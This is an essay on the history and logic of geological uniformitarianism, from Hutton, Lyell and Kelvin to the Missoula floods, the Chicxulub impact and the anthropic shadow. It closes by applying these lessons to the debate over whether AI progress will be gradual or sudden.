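# Uniformitarianism as a rule of reasoning, and what it can and cannot say about sudden change

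## From Hutton to Kelvin: reasoning from present causes, 1788 to 1900

Uniformitarianism is the geological doctrine that causes now in operation, such as rivers, tides, earthquakes and volcanoes, explain how the Earth came to look as it does. James Hutton gave it its first full statement in the 1780s and Charles Lyell its most famous one in the 1830s. Textbooks summarize it as "the present is the key to the past". The motto doesn't specify whether it is the laws of physics, the kinds of cause at work, the speed at which they work, or the general condition of the planet that must have stayed the same. These are separate assumptions supported by very different evidence, and much of the trouble in the doctrine's history comes from confusing them. Anyone who reasons from familiar experience to unfamiliar cases can make the same mistake, including people who now disagree over whether artificial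 intelligence will continue to improve gradually or will improve suddenly.

### Hutton's junctions and Lyell's rule

Hutton's case rested on places where two bodies of rock meet. At Glen Tilt, in the Scottish Highlands, he found granite that had pushed its way into schist. The granite must have been molten then, and it could not be the primordial rock that a rival school took it for. In 1788 he went by boat along the Berwickshire coast with John Playfair and James Hall, two friends who later wrote books on his theory. At Siccar Point they saw nearly upright beds of greywacke, a hard grey sandstone, beneath almost flat beds of red sandstone.

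Hutton could make sense of such a junction only as a long sequence of events. Sediment settles in level sheets, so the grey beds had begun flat on a sea floor. They hardened, something tipped them on end and raised them above the sea, and weather wore their upper edges down to an even surface. That surface went under water again, collected the sediment that became the red sandstone, and rose a second time. Each stage has a counterpart today, and most are too slow for one person to notice any progress, so the whole sequence needed an enormous amount of time. Hutton wrote that he found "no vestige of a beginning,–no prospect of an end". Critics took this to mean that the Earth had always existed. The biologist T. H. Huxley, in *Geological Reform* (1869), thought the charge unjust, since Hutton had described only the limit of what he could see in the rocks. Hutton claimed only to take "things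 such as I find them at present" and reason from them to what must have been.

Lyell turned the practice into a rule in his *Principles of Geology*, published in three volumes between 1830 and 1833. According to Chancellor, in *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology*, Lyell's plan followed Newton's demand for a *vera causa*, or true cause: an explanation should use only causes that we know to exist and that can produce the effect. So Lyell catalogued causes at work today in the first two volumes and used them to account for the rocks in the third. The picture at the front of the first volume shows the columns of a Roman market at Pozzuoli, near Naples, which are about 12 metres tall. The lowest 4 metres are smooth, and marine molluscs have bored into the next 3 metres. So since Roman times the ground had sunk far enough to put the bored stone under the sea and had risen again, without toppling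 the columns.

If sixteen centuries could do that, Lyell wanted his readers to consider what such changes could do over a far longer past, and he used Etna as his example. The volcano is built of lava and ash from many eruptions, and the recorded ones account for only a small part of it, so at anything like the recorded rate it took an immense time to build. Yet the marine beds beneath it contain shells mostly of species that still live in the Mediterranean, so even that immense time was a late and short part of the Earth's history. The argument is good, but it assumes that Etna grew at something like the recorded rate, not just that it has always been a volcano. If its early eruptions had been a hundred times larger than the recorded ones, the mountain could be young.

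Lyell did make the stronger claim that present causes had always had about their present strength. Few geologists in 1830 objected to explaining the past by present causes, but his insistence on their steady strength set him apart. In a letter written while he was still working on the book, he denied that they had ever worked with "different degrees of energy" from today's.

Lyell's catalogue of causes could mislead him even about the present. Linnaeus and others had reported that land around the Baltic was rising out of the sea. Lyell knew of no earthquakes there that could lift it, so he mocked the reports. A few years later, as Chancellor recounts, Lyell saw the evidence for himself and had to retract his criticism.

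### Four claims under one word

The historian Martin Rudwick separated four claims that Lyell had grouped together as "uniformity". Romano (2015) examines them in light of current geology in *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*.

| Claim | What stays the same | Romano's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity of law | The laws of nature, at all times and places | Every science assumes it |
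| Uniformity of process | The kinds of cause that shape the Earth | True of some processes and some periods only |
| Uniformity of rate | The pace and intensity of change | False, with an asteroid impact among the counterexamples |
| Uniformity of state | The general condition of the planet, which fluctuates but goes nowhere | False |

Uniformity of state was the boldest of the four. Lyell held that climate wandered around a mean, so warm conditions would one day return to the Arctic and corals would grow there again. He also held that the apparent progress of life from fish to mammals was an illusion due to gaps in the fossil record, and he predicted that mammals would turn up in greater numbers in older and older rocks. Chancellor traces this view to an anxiety about human origins, because a record of progress would support the idea that humans had developed from animals. Lyell accepted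 the evolution of life only in the tenth edition of his book.

In 1965 the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould cut the list to two in a paper called *Is Uniformitarianism Necessary?* Methodological uniformity is the working assumption that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. Substantive uniformity is the testable claim that rates of change or material conditions have stayed constant. Gould judged methodological uniformity superfluous because all empirical sciences assume it, so a geologist who affirms it says only that geology is a science. He judged substantive uniformity false. He also thought it harmful, because anyone who commits to it in advance will not consider hypotheses that the evidence may call for.

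Both verdicts have held up, but neither covers actualism, the rule working geologists mostly rely on. They interpret past traces by comparing them with processes observable today, without assuming anything about the rates of those processes. This is a stronger claim than constant laws but a weaker one than constant rates, and its reliability varies from case to case. Romano points out that living things now control much of the chemistry of the air and the way sediment forms. Today's rivers and shores are therefore a poor guide to the planet before life appeared, although the laws of chemistry were the same.

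### The catastrophists' reply

The word "uniformitarian" comes from the Cambridge polymath William Whewell's 1832 review of Lyell's second volume. Whewell asked whether the changes in the Earth had been uniform in intensity "on a long average", or had come in violent epochs separated by long quiet periods. He called those who gave the second answer catastrophists. Both sides accepted that disasters happen. Lyell wrote whole chapters on earthquakes, and Romano is right that one more disaster in the record refutes neither side as Whewell defined them. The catastrophists claimed that rare events, far more intense than any on human record, had made the main features of the Earth's surface.

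Lyell's critics had a better reply to him than their later reputation suggests. *Lyell, interrupted* (Dresow 2026) quotes two of its clearest statements. Adam Sedgwick, president of the Geological Society of London, told its members in 1831 that Lyell had confused "the immutable and primary laws of matter" with the changeable results of their "irregular combination". Lyell's theory assumed that nature had never combined ingredients in ways people had not seen, which to Sedgwick made "the poverty of our own knowledge" the measure of what nature can do. Roderick Murchison, a friend of Lyell's, wrote in 1854 that he shared Lyell's belief in constant laws and was happy to follow him in reasoning from present to past. But he saw evidence in the rocks that there had been, at intervals, "causes in action of much greater intensity" than any that humans had witnessed.

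Sedgwick and Murchison rejected the argument that rivers and volcanoes must always have acted with their present strength because they obey laws of nature that do not change. The conclusion does not follow, because a law determines only what a cause will do in given circumstances. How hard a river cuts depends on how much water is in it as well as on the law of gravity. The rate of a process can be written as r = f(s), where f stands for the laws and s for the state of the Earth at the time. If f is constant, r is constant only if s is also constant or r happens not to depend on s. To get from constant laws to constant rates, Lyell also had to assume uniformity of state, which was the claim his contemporaries found hardest to believe.

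Huxley made the same point in 1869 with a clock. Its pendulum moves regularly, but "the striking of the clock is essentially a catastrophe". The hammer could be made to set off a barrel of gunpowder, and a clockmaker could arrange for it to strike at irregular intervals, never twice with the same force. The mechanism would still obey the same laws throughout. Huxley imagined two schools of clock theorists, one studying the pendulum and the other the hammer. An observer who arrived after one stroke and left before the next could record the pendulum's motion accurately without having any reason to suspect that the clock strikes.

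None of this establishes that any particular catastrophe took place, and freedom to assume causes of any strength can lead to wrong explanations. In 1823 William Buckland, Lyell's teacher at Oxford, explained certain deposits in the English Midlands as relics of the biblical flood. By the 1840s geologists had recognised them as the work of glaciers. Glaciers can still be observed in the Alps, though not in the Midlands, so the better explanation kept to a known kind of cause but dropped the assumption that conditions had stayed constant. Huxley praised the uniformitarians for making geologists exhaust known causes before turning to unknown ones. That is sound advice on where to look first, but it does not guarantee that known causes will be sufficient.

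### How far the doctrine spread

Gould argued in a 1987 book that the confusion lasted because Lyell had "pulled a fast one" by giving the same name to principles of method that every scientist accepts and to doubtful claims about rates and states. In Gould's account, readers accepted the claims along with the principles. Dresow objects that the readers who mattered kept the two apart. Sedgwick and Murchison explicitly accepted the method but rejected the claims about intensity. The American geologist William Morris Davis made the same distinction in 1895, when he described a reasonable uniformitarianism that put no rigid limit on past rates.

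Lyell may not have been playing a trick. *Charles Lyell, Geologic Change and "Causes Now in Operation"* (2007) presents constant kind and constant degree as assumptions of method that followed from Lyell's strict interpretation of the *vera causa* doctrine, as the astronomer John Herschel had stated it. On that reading, Lyell was being scrupulous, because he declined to assume that causes had acted at strengths nobody had observed. This account is more sympathetic than Gould's, but Lyell's caution about what to assume is not evidence of what happened.

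Dresow's larger finding is that strict uniformitarianism was a minority view in the United States and continental Europe for decades. This contradicts the textbook story, in which Lyell won the argument in the 1830s and his doctrine ruled geology until a new generation of catastrophists challenged it in the 1970s and 1980s. Huxley already called it "eminently a British doctrine" in 1869, and doubted that any living geologist held it in absolute form. Geologists on the Continent were studying mountain-building, and Lyell's slow vertical uplift did little to explain the great folded sheets of rock in the Alps. The Austrian Eduard Suess, who wrote the leading synthesis of the period, made room for huge floods and large-scale movements of the crust. In America, James Dwight Dana compared the Earth's history to the growth of an animal from a germ, and Thomas Chamberlin held that the contracting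 planet went through periodic upheavals. When Edward Berry defended slow and orderly change in 1929, he presented himself as protesting against "a firmly established tradition". Lyell came back into fashion only from the 1940s. Dresow's evidence is mostly what prominent theorists published, and field geologists may have thought otherwise, but it is enough to show that Lyell's doctrine did not rule geology continuously.

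### Kelvin's cooling Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made the most damaging attack on strict uniformity in Lyell's lifetime. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), he complained that geologists had overlooked thermodynamics. The Earth and the Sun both lose heat, so the store of energy behind volcanoes and storms must run down. Kelvin compared the Earth to a warship that has been firing for five hours without fresh supplies and must have less gunpowder on board than at the start, whatever its rate of fire. Lyell had suggested that underground chemical reactions could keep themselves going, because their heat would drive electric currents that separated the chemicals so that they could react again. Kelvin objected that this was like a clock that winds itself. Sedgwick had already argued that constant laws do not imply constant rates, and Kelvin went further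 by using a constant law to argue that constant rates could not last for ever.

He went on to estimate when the cooling began. Measurements underground showed that temperature rises with depth, on average by about 1 °F for every 50 feet. Kelvin modelled the Earth as solid rock that started at one high temperature throughout, with a surface that turned cold at time zero and stayed cold. Over the periods in question only an outer skin has time to cool, so he could ignore the planet's curvature and treat the ground as a flat slab of endless depth. Heat then moves according to Fourier's equation,

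∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the temperature at depth x after time t, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly temperature differences even out in a material. Eremenko (2021), in *Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth*, gives the derivation in a few lines. If T is the initial temperature above that of the surface, the gradient G just below the surface is

G = T / √(πκt), and therefore t = T² / (πκG²).

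As the cold outer layer thickens, the temperature gradient falls, halving each time the cooling time quadruples. Kelvin used about 3,900 °C for the initial temperature T, 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s for the thermal diffusivity κ and 0.0365 °C per metre for the surface gradient G. Dividing T by G gives about 107,000 metres, and squaring that and dividing by πκ gives 3.0 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 96 million years. Kelvin's own figure was 98 million, which rose to 200 million if he assumed a higher melting temperature for rock. Since nobody knew how well rock conducts heat at high temperatures, he allowed a range from 20 million to 400 million years.

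Huxley first replied that geologists could accept Kelvin's 100 million years. If the fossil-bearing strata are 100,000 feet thick in total, they needed to grow by only about an eightieth of an inch a year. He then compared mathematics to a mill, where "what you get out depends upon what you put in", and questioned whether the Earth was only a cooling mass, as Kelvin's model assumed.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, far older than Kelvin calculated. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) shows that his measurements did not cause the error, because his calculation still gives between 24 and 96 million years with modern values. If the Earth had cooled for 4.5 billion years in the way Kelvin assumed, the ground would warm by about 5 °C per kilometre of depth. The observed figure he used is about seven times that, so something keeps the rock near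 the surface hot.

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, identified a possible flaw in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. He tried to persuade Kelvin in private, failed, and published in *Nature* in 1895. Perry accepted the physics but questioned the assumption that heat travels through the deep Earth as slowly as it does through surface rock. If the interior can flow, even very slowly, convection keeps bringing hot material to the underside of a thin solid lid. The temperature gradient in the lid then stays steep for far longer than it would in a solid slab cooling from the outside in. With a lid 50 kilometres thick and a well-mixed interior, Perry's model fits the measured gradient at any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

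Kelvin thought he had a good reason to dismiss Perry's argument, because the tides showed that the outer part of the Earth is as rigid as steel. But the tides test rigidity over hours, and Perry was asking about a thousand million years. He reminded Kelvin of cobbler's wax, which Kelvin himself liked to use in a demonstration. The wax resists a quick push, but bullets laid on top sink through it within a year. Kelvin, a leading critic of the uniformitarians, had measured a property over a short time and assumed that it held over a long one. His model used the same laws of heat as Perry's but left out one way for heat to move, which made his answer wrong by a factor of nearly fifty.

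Most popular accounts, including Eremenko's note, attribute Kelvin's error to radioactivity instead. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that radioactive decay gives off heat, and the following year Ernest Rutherford told an audience that included Kelvin that this removed the limit on the Earth's age. England, Molnar and Richter show why it would have changed Kelvin's result very little. Radioactive heating equals about half of the heat that now leaves the planet, but it is spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres deep. In Kelvin's model, conduction over 100 million years can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, about 5 percent of the mantle's volume, and the radioactive heat produced there barely alters the temperature gradient. Perry's objection therefore mattered more to the calculation, although radioactivity later gave geologists a reliable way to date rocks.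 Kelvin's other estimate, that the Sun could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years, was wrong because he did not know about nuclear fusion. The two estimates were wrong for different reasons, but their agreement made Kelvin more confident in both.

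## Floods, an asteroid and the limits of a short record

Sedgwick and Murchison had shown that constant laws leave room for catastrophes, but they had no example that everyone had to accept. Twentieth-century geologists found two: a flood that swept across the north-western United States during the last ice age, and an asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago. In both cases they compared old traces with processes they could observe, as Lyell had recommended, and inferred an event far larger than any that people had witnessed.

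### A flood without a source

The Channeled Scabland of eastern Washington is a plateau of bare black basalt with dry canyons, abandoned waterfalls and huge mounds of gravel. J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Channeled Scablands of the Columbia Plateau* (1923) that an immense flood had formed it. Two years later he traced the flood down to a gap on the Columbia River, and a colleague calculated that nearly 2 million cubic metres of water a second had flowed through it.

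*The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker, 2008) describes a meeting in Washington, DC, in January 1927, to which members of the US Geological Survey came with prepared criticisms of Bretz's flood hypothesis. James Gilluly calculated that neither a sudden warm spell nor a volcano under the ice sheet, the two sources Bretz had considered, could have supplied so much water. This was a fair objection, but other critics had to strain to avoid a flood. Four outlets from one basin have floors at about the same height, which suggests that water once poured through all of them together. Oscar Meinzer proposed that the river had cut them one at a time and that later earth movements had happened to bring them level.

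In 1938 Richard Foster Flint of Yale attributed part of the scabland to "leisurely streams with normal discharge". He had some reason to doubt a flood, since he had made his early reputation partly by showing that a supposed ice-age flood in Connecticut had never happened. He pointed out that the Snake River in Idaho runs through similar scabland, and that nobody had proposed a great flood there. He assumed that the present river had made the landscape around it, but thirty years later Harold Malde showed that a lake had burst out and scoured that valley too.

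Joseph Pardee of the Geological Survey had described a possible source in 1910: Glacial Lake Missoula in western Montana, which had held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water behind a lobe of the ice sheet. Pardee suggested it to Bretz in 1925, and Bretz adopted the idea by 1928, but most geologists changed their minds only after Pardee spoke at a meeting in 1940. On the old lake floor he had found gravel ripples up to 15 metres high and as much as 150 metres apart, which he took as evidence that the ice dam had failed suddenly. At the rate Bretz's colleague had calculated, about 160 cubic kilometres a day, the lake would have emptied in less than two weeks. In the 1950s Bretz's team found giant ripples on a surface that Flint had called a river terrace. By 1969, in *The Lake Missoula Floods and the Channeled Scabland*, Bretz was describing repeated outbursts.

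Baker blames the long resistance on Lyell's version of uniformitarianism. That can only be part of the explanation, because strict uniformity was a minority view among American theorists in the 1920s, and Gilluly objected because the water was unaccounted for. The lake was a source for that water, and its sudden drainage was a familiar kind of cause, since glaciers still release sudden, though much smaller, floods in Iceland. Baker reports in *J Harlen Bretz the cataclysmic Late Pleistocene mega flooding origin* (2023) that geologists have since found traces of similar floods over much of the Earth.

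### The iridium clock

At Gubbio, in the Italian Apennines, a centimetre of clay lies between limestone formed at the end of the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs, and the limestone that followed. Most species of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells, disappear at the clay. The geologist Walter Alvarez wondered how long the layer had taken to form, according to *The Day the Mesozoic Died*, an account of the discovery. If clay had settled at its normal rate while no limestone was forming, the layer would have taken about 5,000 years.

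Walter's father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested using iridium as a clock. The metal is rare in the Earth's crust, probably because most of it sank into the core, but it is much more common in meteorites. Fine meteoritic dust falls everywhere, and if it falls at a steady rate, the amount of iridium in a layer measures how long the layer took to build up. The work that established the asteroid impact therefore began by assuming that this dust falls at a constant rate.

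Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, nuclear chemists at Berkeley, measured the iridium by bombarding samples with neutrons and recording the gamma rays it then gave off. In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) reported iridium at about 30 times the background level at Gubbio, 160 times at the Danish sea cliff of Stevns Klint and 20 times at a site in New Zealand. If the dust carrying the iridium had fallen steadily, the Gubbio figure would mean that ordinary clay had reached the sea floor at about a thirtieth of its usual rate. But the boundary clay also differed in composition from the clay above and below it, which slower settling would not explain, so the extra iridium must have had another source.

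The team first considered a nearby supernova. That would have left plutonium-244, which they looked for and did not find. The ratio of the two iridium isotopes also matched the solar system's to within 1.5 percent. They settled on an asteroid, and estimated its mass as

M = sA / (fk),

where s is the iridium in each square centimetre of the layer, A is the Earth's surface area, f is the share of iridium in a typical primitive meteorite, and k is the share of the debris that reached the stratosphere and could spread around the world. At Gubbio s was 8 × 10⁻⁹ grams per square centimetre. A is 5.1 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and f is 0.5 × 10⁻⁶.

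Alvarez and colleagues estimated k, the fraction of ejected material that reaches the stratosphere, from the August 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, a volcano between Java and Sumatra. The eruption threw about 18 cubic kilometres of material into the air, of which about 4 reached the stratosphere and stayed there for two years or more, giving a k of 0.22. Alvarez and colleagues said they used this figure only because they had no other, and warned that an impact and an eruption are very different explosions.

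The published value of sA/f is 7.4 × 10¹⁶ grams, and dividing it by 0.22 gives a mass of 3.4 × 10¹⁷ grams. At a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre, that is a ball 6.6 kilometres across. The printed inputs give 8.2 × 10¹⁶ grams before the division, but correcting this raises the diameter only to 6.9 kilometres, because the diameter depends on the cube root of the mass. The cube root also limits the error from a wrong estimate about Krakatoa. If all the debris had reached the stratosphere, the diameter would be 4 kilometres, and if only a tenth of Krakatoa's share had, it would be 14. The Danish clay, which has ten times as much iridium as the Italian, also gives 14 kilometres.

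The thickness of the clay gave another estimate of the asteroid's diameter: 7.5 kilometres, if half of the layer was fallout and the asteroid threw up 60 times its own mass of rock. Astronomers estimated that about 700 asteroids wider than 1 kilometre cross the Earth's orbit. The number falls roughly with the square of the diameter, so about seven should be wider than 10 kilometres. Each takes an average of 200 million years to hit the Earth, so one should hit about every 30 million years. The team adopted Eugene Shoemaker's more careful estimate of 100 million years, which roughly matched the five great extinctions of the past 570 million years. The team also estimated that a dust cloud a thousand times Krakatoa's would have stopped photosynthesis and so starved the animals that depended on plants.

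Alvarez and colleagues concluded that the asteroid was 10 ± 4 kilometres wide. The agreement between their estimates was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the iridium and clay calculations both used the Krakatoa fraction, and the team had chosen the collision interval partly to fit the extinctions. Kelvin had earlier relied too much on the agreement between two estimates. But the team also made predictions that others could test. One was that magnetic dating in New Mexico, which seemed to show that dinosaurs had outlived the plankton, would turn out to be wrong. Later magnetic work on the same rocks removed the conflict. Astronomy's *June 6, 1980* (2025) notes that the extinction's date has also been revised, from 65 to 66 million years ago.

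### Chicxulub and the Deccan Traps

The crater specialist Richard Grieve had told the team to expect a crater about 200 kilometres wide. No known crater fitted, and the team estimated a chance of about two thirds that the object had fallen in the ocean. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified the crater at Chicxulub, on the coast of Yucatán in Mexico, where the oil geophysicists Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo had reported a buried circular structure ten years earlier. The crater is about 180 kilometres across and contains melted rock and quartz with the fractures typical of an impact. In 2013 Paul Renne and colleagues dated the impact and the extinction to within about 32,000 years of each other. Drilling later recovered an iridium-rich layer from inside the crater. The evidence from the crater does not depend on data from Krakatoa, so it provided the independent check that the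 1980 calculations lacked.

The rival explanation is the Deccan Traps, a vast pile of lava in western India that built up in less than a million years, starting before the extinction and ending after it. Gases from the eruptions could have cooled the climate with sulphur, warmed it with carbon dioxide and made the oceans more acidic. Gerta Keller of Princeton, the best-known defender of this view, argued that the Chicxulub impact came some 300,000 years too early to have caused the extinction, but this is hard to reconcile with Renne's dates.

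The remaining argument is about when the eruptions released their gas and how much harm it did. In 2019 one group dated a major pulse of eruptions to the tens of thousands of years before the extinction, while another found that about three quarters of the lava erupted after it. Gas can escape before the lava does, so the volume of lava does not show how much gas had been released by then. In 2020 Pincelli Hull and colleagues used ocean temperatures and a model of the carbon cycle to argue that the main release of gas had begun and ended well before the impact, and that only the impact coincided with the extinction. In a 2023 statistical model by Alexander Cox and Brenhin Keller, however, Deccan gases alone could account for the changes in climate and carbon. Their result makes the volcanoes harder to dismiss, but it does not show that the gases caused sudden death across land and sea. Most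 specialists now regard the impact as the main cause, but they still disagree about how far the eruptions had weakened life beforehand or slowed its recovery.

Neither explanation is compatible with constant rates of geological change, so supporters of both are catastrophists in Whewell's sense of the word. The largest lava eruption with good written accounts, at Laki in Iceland in 1783, produced about 15 cubic kilometres of lava, whereas the Deccan eruptions produced at least hundreds of thousands.

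### What geologists kept

Geologists gave up the assumption that rates stay constant, but they still assumed that the laws of nature do, which they needed to calculate the size of an asteroid from a centimetre of clay. They also continued to compare old traces with known processes. The eruption of Krakatoa was thousands of times too small to serve as a direct model of the impact, but it showed that fine dust can circle the globe and stay up for years. A present-day analogue can help establish that a catastrophe happened if investigators use it to learn how a process works and do not treat its size as a limit.

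The philosopher Meghan Page argued in *The Role of Historical Science in Methodological Actualism* (2021) that geologists also use the past to test whether regularities observed today are stable. One of her examples is the large-scale circulation of water in the Atlantic. Reconstructions of its past behaviour have led researchers to suspect that it is unstable, although it has appeared much steadier in the period of direct measurement. Another is the use of ice cores to reconstruct climate. Isotopes in the ice vary with temperature, but a relation that holds between places today need not hold across time. In central Greenland, temperatures measured down a borehole showed that warming at the end of the last ice age had been about twice as large as the modern relation implied. The physics was the same, but the modern calibration depended on conditions that were different at that time.

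Page called this approach "methodological actualism" and defined it by the assumption that natural laws do not vary, much as Gould had defined methodological uniformity. Dresow (2023), in *Actualism and Uniformitarianism*, accepts Page's conclusions about the science but objects to the definition, because other sciences share this assumption and so it cannot explain why geologists work as they do. Dresow follows the historian Naomi Oreskes in treating uniformitarianism as a practice in which geologists go where a process is operating, observe what it leaves behind, and compare that with old rock. For example, a geologist might visit a lakeshore to learn what made the ripples in a sandstone. On this account, the past-to-present tests that Page describes are a newer practice, which geologists adopted because comparison with the present had sometimes misled them.

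Dresow's version fits the history better, since Bretz and Flint accepted the same laws of physics but disagreed about what a river could do. But Dresow's version describes a practice, which can't be true or false, and anyone who uses it to make a forecast still has to say which regularity they expect to continue. Page's question of whether anyone has tested that regularity under different conditions is then more useful.

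### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Bretz's critics relied on experience of rivers that covered a few centuries. The limits of such a record are easy to calculate if an event occurs at random at a constant average rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T years is then

P(none) = e^(−λT).

For an impact that comes once in 100 million years, λT over 5,000 years of written records is 0.00005, and the probability of a blank record is 99.995 percent. If such impacts came a hundred times as often, once in a million years, that probability would still be 99.5 percent. A blank record is almost equally likely at either rate, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

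The same calculation can give the highest rate that 5,000 quiet years leave reasonably open. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/T, or about one event in 1,700 years. If the true rate were higher than that, a blank record would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. This limit is still about 60,000 times the rate that Alvarez and colleagues adopted for large impacts. Lowering it to one event in 100 million years would take 300 million quiet years.

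Researchers can extend the record with craters and sediments. They can also estimate the number of large asteroids from counts of small ones, provided that the relation between size and number holds across the whole range. The 1980 team did this when it extrapolated from 700 smaller asteroids to an estimate of seven large ones.

This reasoning assumes that the rate λ stays constant, and it may not. Lake Missoula burst repeatedly while an ice sheet blocked its valley, and has not done so since the ice melted. The absence of such floods over the past 10,000 years is a fair guide to the risk in Montana today, but anyone who used it to estimate the risk while the ice sheet was there would get a figure far too low. A longer record helps only if the conditions that set the rate were similar throughout.

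### The anthropic shadow

Some catastrophes may also be missing from the record because a disaster that ended the line of life leading to human beings would have left nobody to find its traces. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to systematically underestimate how often the worst events happen.

Suppose that in each long period a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and that observers' ancestors survive an eruption with probability Q. A period can then end in three ways: no eruption, with probability 1 − P; an eruption that they survive, with probability PQ; or an eruption that kills them, with probability P(1 − Q). Only the first two leave anyone to look back. Among survivors, the share of periods with an eruption is therefore

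PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

When P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the frequency survivors observe is 0.05/0.55, or 9 percent. If they took it at face value, they would put the risk at about a fifth of its true level. As Q approaches zero, so does the observed frequency, however large P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly destroy humanity.

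The formula is correct, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the conclusion does not follow. The formula starts from a known risk and predicts what survivors will see, whereas people trying to estimate the risk must work backwards from what they see. They also have their own survival as evidence, since long survival is unlikely if deadly eruptions are common.

Suppose that survivors look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, a frequency of 9 percent, with Q = 0.1 as before. They want to know whether P is 50 percent or 9 percent. If they take their survival for granted, the two eruptions favour 50 percent by about 15 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 22 periods was about 79,000 times as likely if P is 9 percent. Together, these favour 9 percent by about 5,000 to 1. Q cancels out of the combined calculation,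 so the survivors reach the same answer as someone counting heads in ordinary coin tosses. Thomas calls the mistake of taking survival for granted base-rate neglect, because it ignores how survival itself changes the probability of each risk level.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that survivors were bound to find themselves alive, just as a fishing net with six-inch holes is bound to catch only large fish. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth from safety. The Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, but sees that it has not. Nobody would tell the Martian to ignore this, and a human on Earth has the same facts about eruptions. Thomas admits that the argument depends on a disputed philosophical question about how to match beliefs to known chances when the outcome affects how many observers exist, but thinks that ordinary reasoning about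 chance should not have to wait for an answer. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also finds that the simple estimate is probably sound, though its author allows a high chance of having missed something.

Thomas makes the stronger argument about inference, but the result offers limited reassurance. The observed frequency becomes a reliable estimate only when the number of periods is large, and written records are far too short for that when the events are rare. Thomas also points out that asteroids at least have a long geological record, whereas new kinds of catastrophe caused by social or technological change do not.

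## The argument over whether AI progress will jump

Some people who forecast artificial intelligence have borrowed terms from geology. In September 2021, a group of AI safety researchers and funders argued online about whether AI would reach human level gradually or in a leap. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, labelled the two camps "gradualists" and "catastrophists", and a summary written the following year kept the labels. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a "gradualist torch" that passed from the economist Robin Hanson to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Nobody in the 2021 discussion claimed to be a uniformitarian. Catastrophists expect an abrupt jump in capability, but gradualists may also expect AI to turn out badly for humans.

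Most of Bretz's critics came to accept his flood because Pardee found traces it had left. People forecasting a jump in AI progress cannot look for similar evidence, such as ripples or iridium, because the event has not happened yet. They have only the past and an assumption about which of its features will continue.

### Which feature of the past continues

Suppose a measure of AI performance was 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years. A forecaster who holds its level constant predicts 8 for the fifth year. One who holds last year's increase constant predicts 12, and one who holds the growth rate constant predicts 16. All three can say they expect the future to resemble the past, but their forecasts for the ninth year are 8, 28 and 256.

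For many technologies the growth rate is the best of these choices. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) starts from the finding that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a rate that differs between technologies. But growth rates can change too. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson argued that economic history is a series of abrupt transitions, each with a drastic rise in the growth rate, and that another may be near. If it followed the earlier pattern, the world economy might double every few weeks. Hanson was also extrapolating from the past, but the pattern he used included jumps in the growth rate.

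Later that year he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in blog posts that the institute published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it took over the world. Hanson compared such a project to an imaginary company that uses its tools to build better tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computers, yet he lost most of his funding within a few years. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

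Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case was different because what his team produced did little to help it produce more. He also thought farming was too modest a comparison for AI and preferred the arrival of human brains. Hanson replied that the winners of the farming and industrial transitions had shut out their rivals far less than early life or early humans had, mainly because information now leaks more easily. So although he expected growth to rise suddenly, he doubted that one small team would capture it.

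In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that an opponent was "just extending the same graph on outward". Hanson later protested, in a reply to *Outside view as conversation-halter*, that his case had never rested only on projecting a new jump from the last three. Three transitions alone give little basis for estimating the size or date of a fourth.

### Would a slightly worse version come first?

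In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued from how people develop technology. He held that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people want it and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. By this reasoning, an AI slightly less than incredibly intelligent would transform the world before an incredibly intelligent one arrived.

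He proposed as a test that world output should double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years, so even this "slow takeoff" would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same distinction between discontinuous progress and fast but continuous progress.

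In 2021 Christiano also argued that larger rewards lead more people to look for improvements and use up the easy ones, so he expected AI progress to become less jumpy as the industry grew. The Wright brothers could get ahead of everyone else because few people were trying to fly and the first aeroplanes were worth little.

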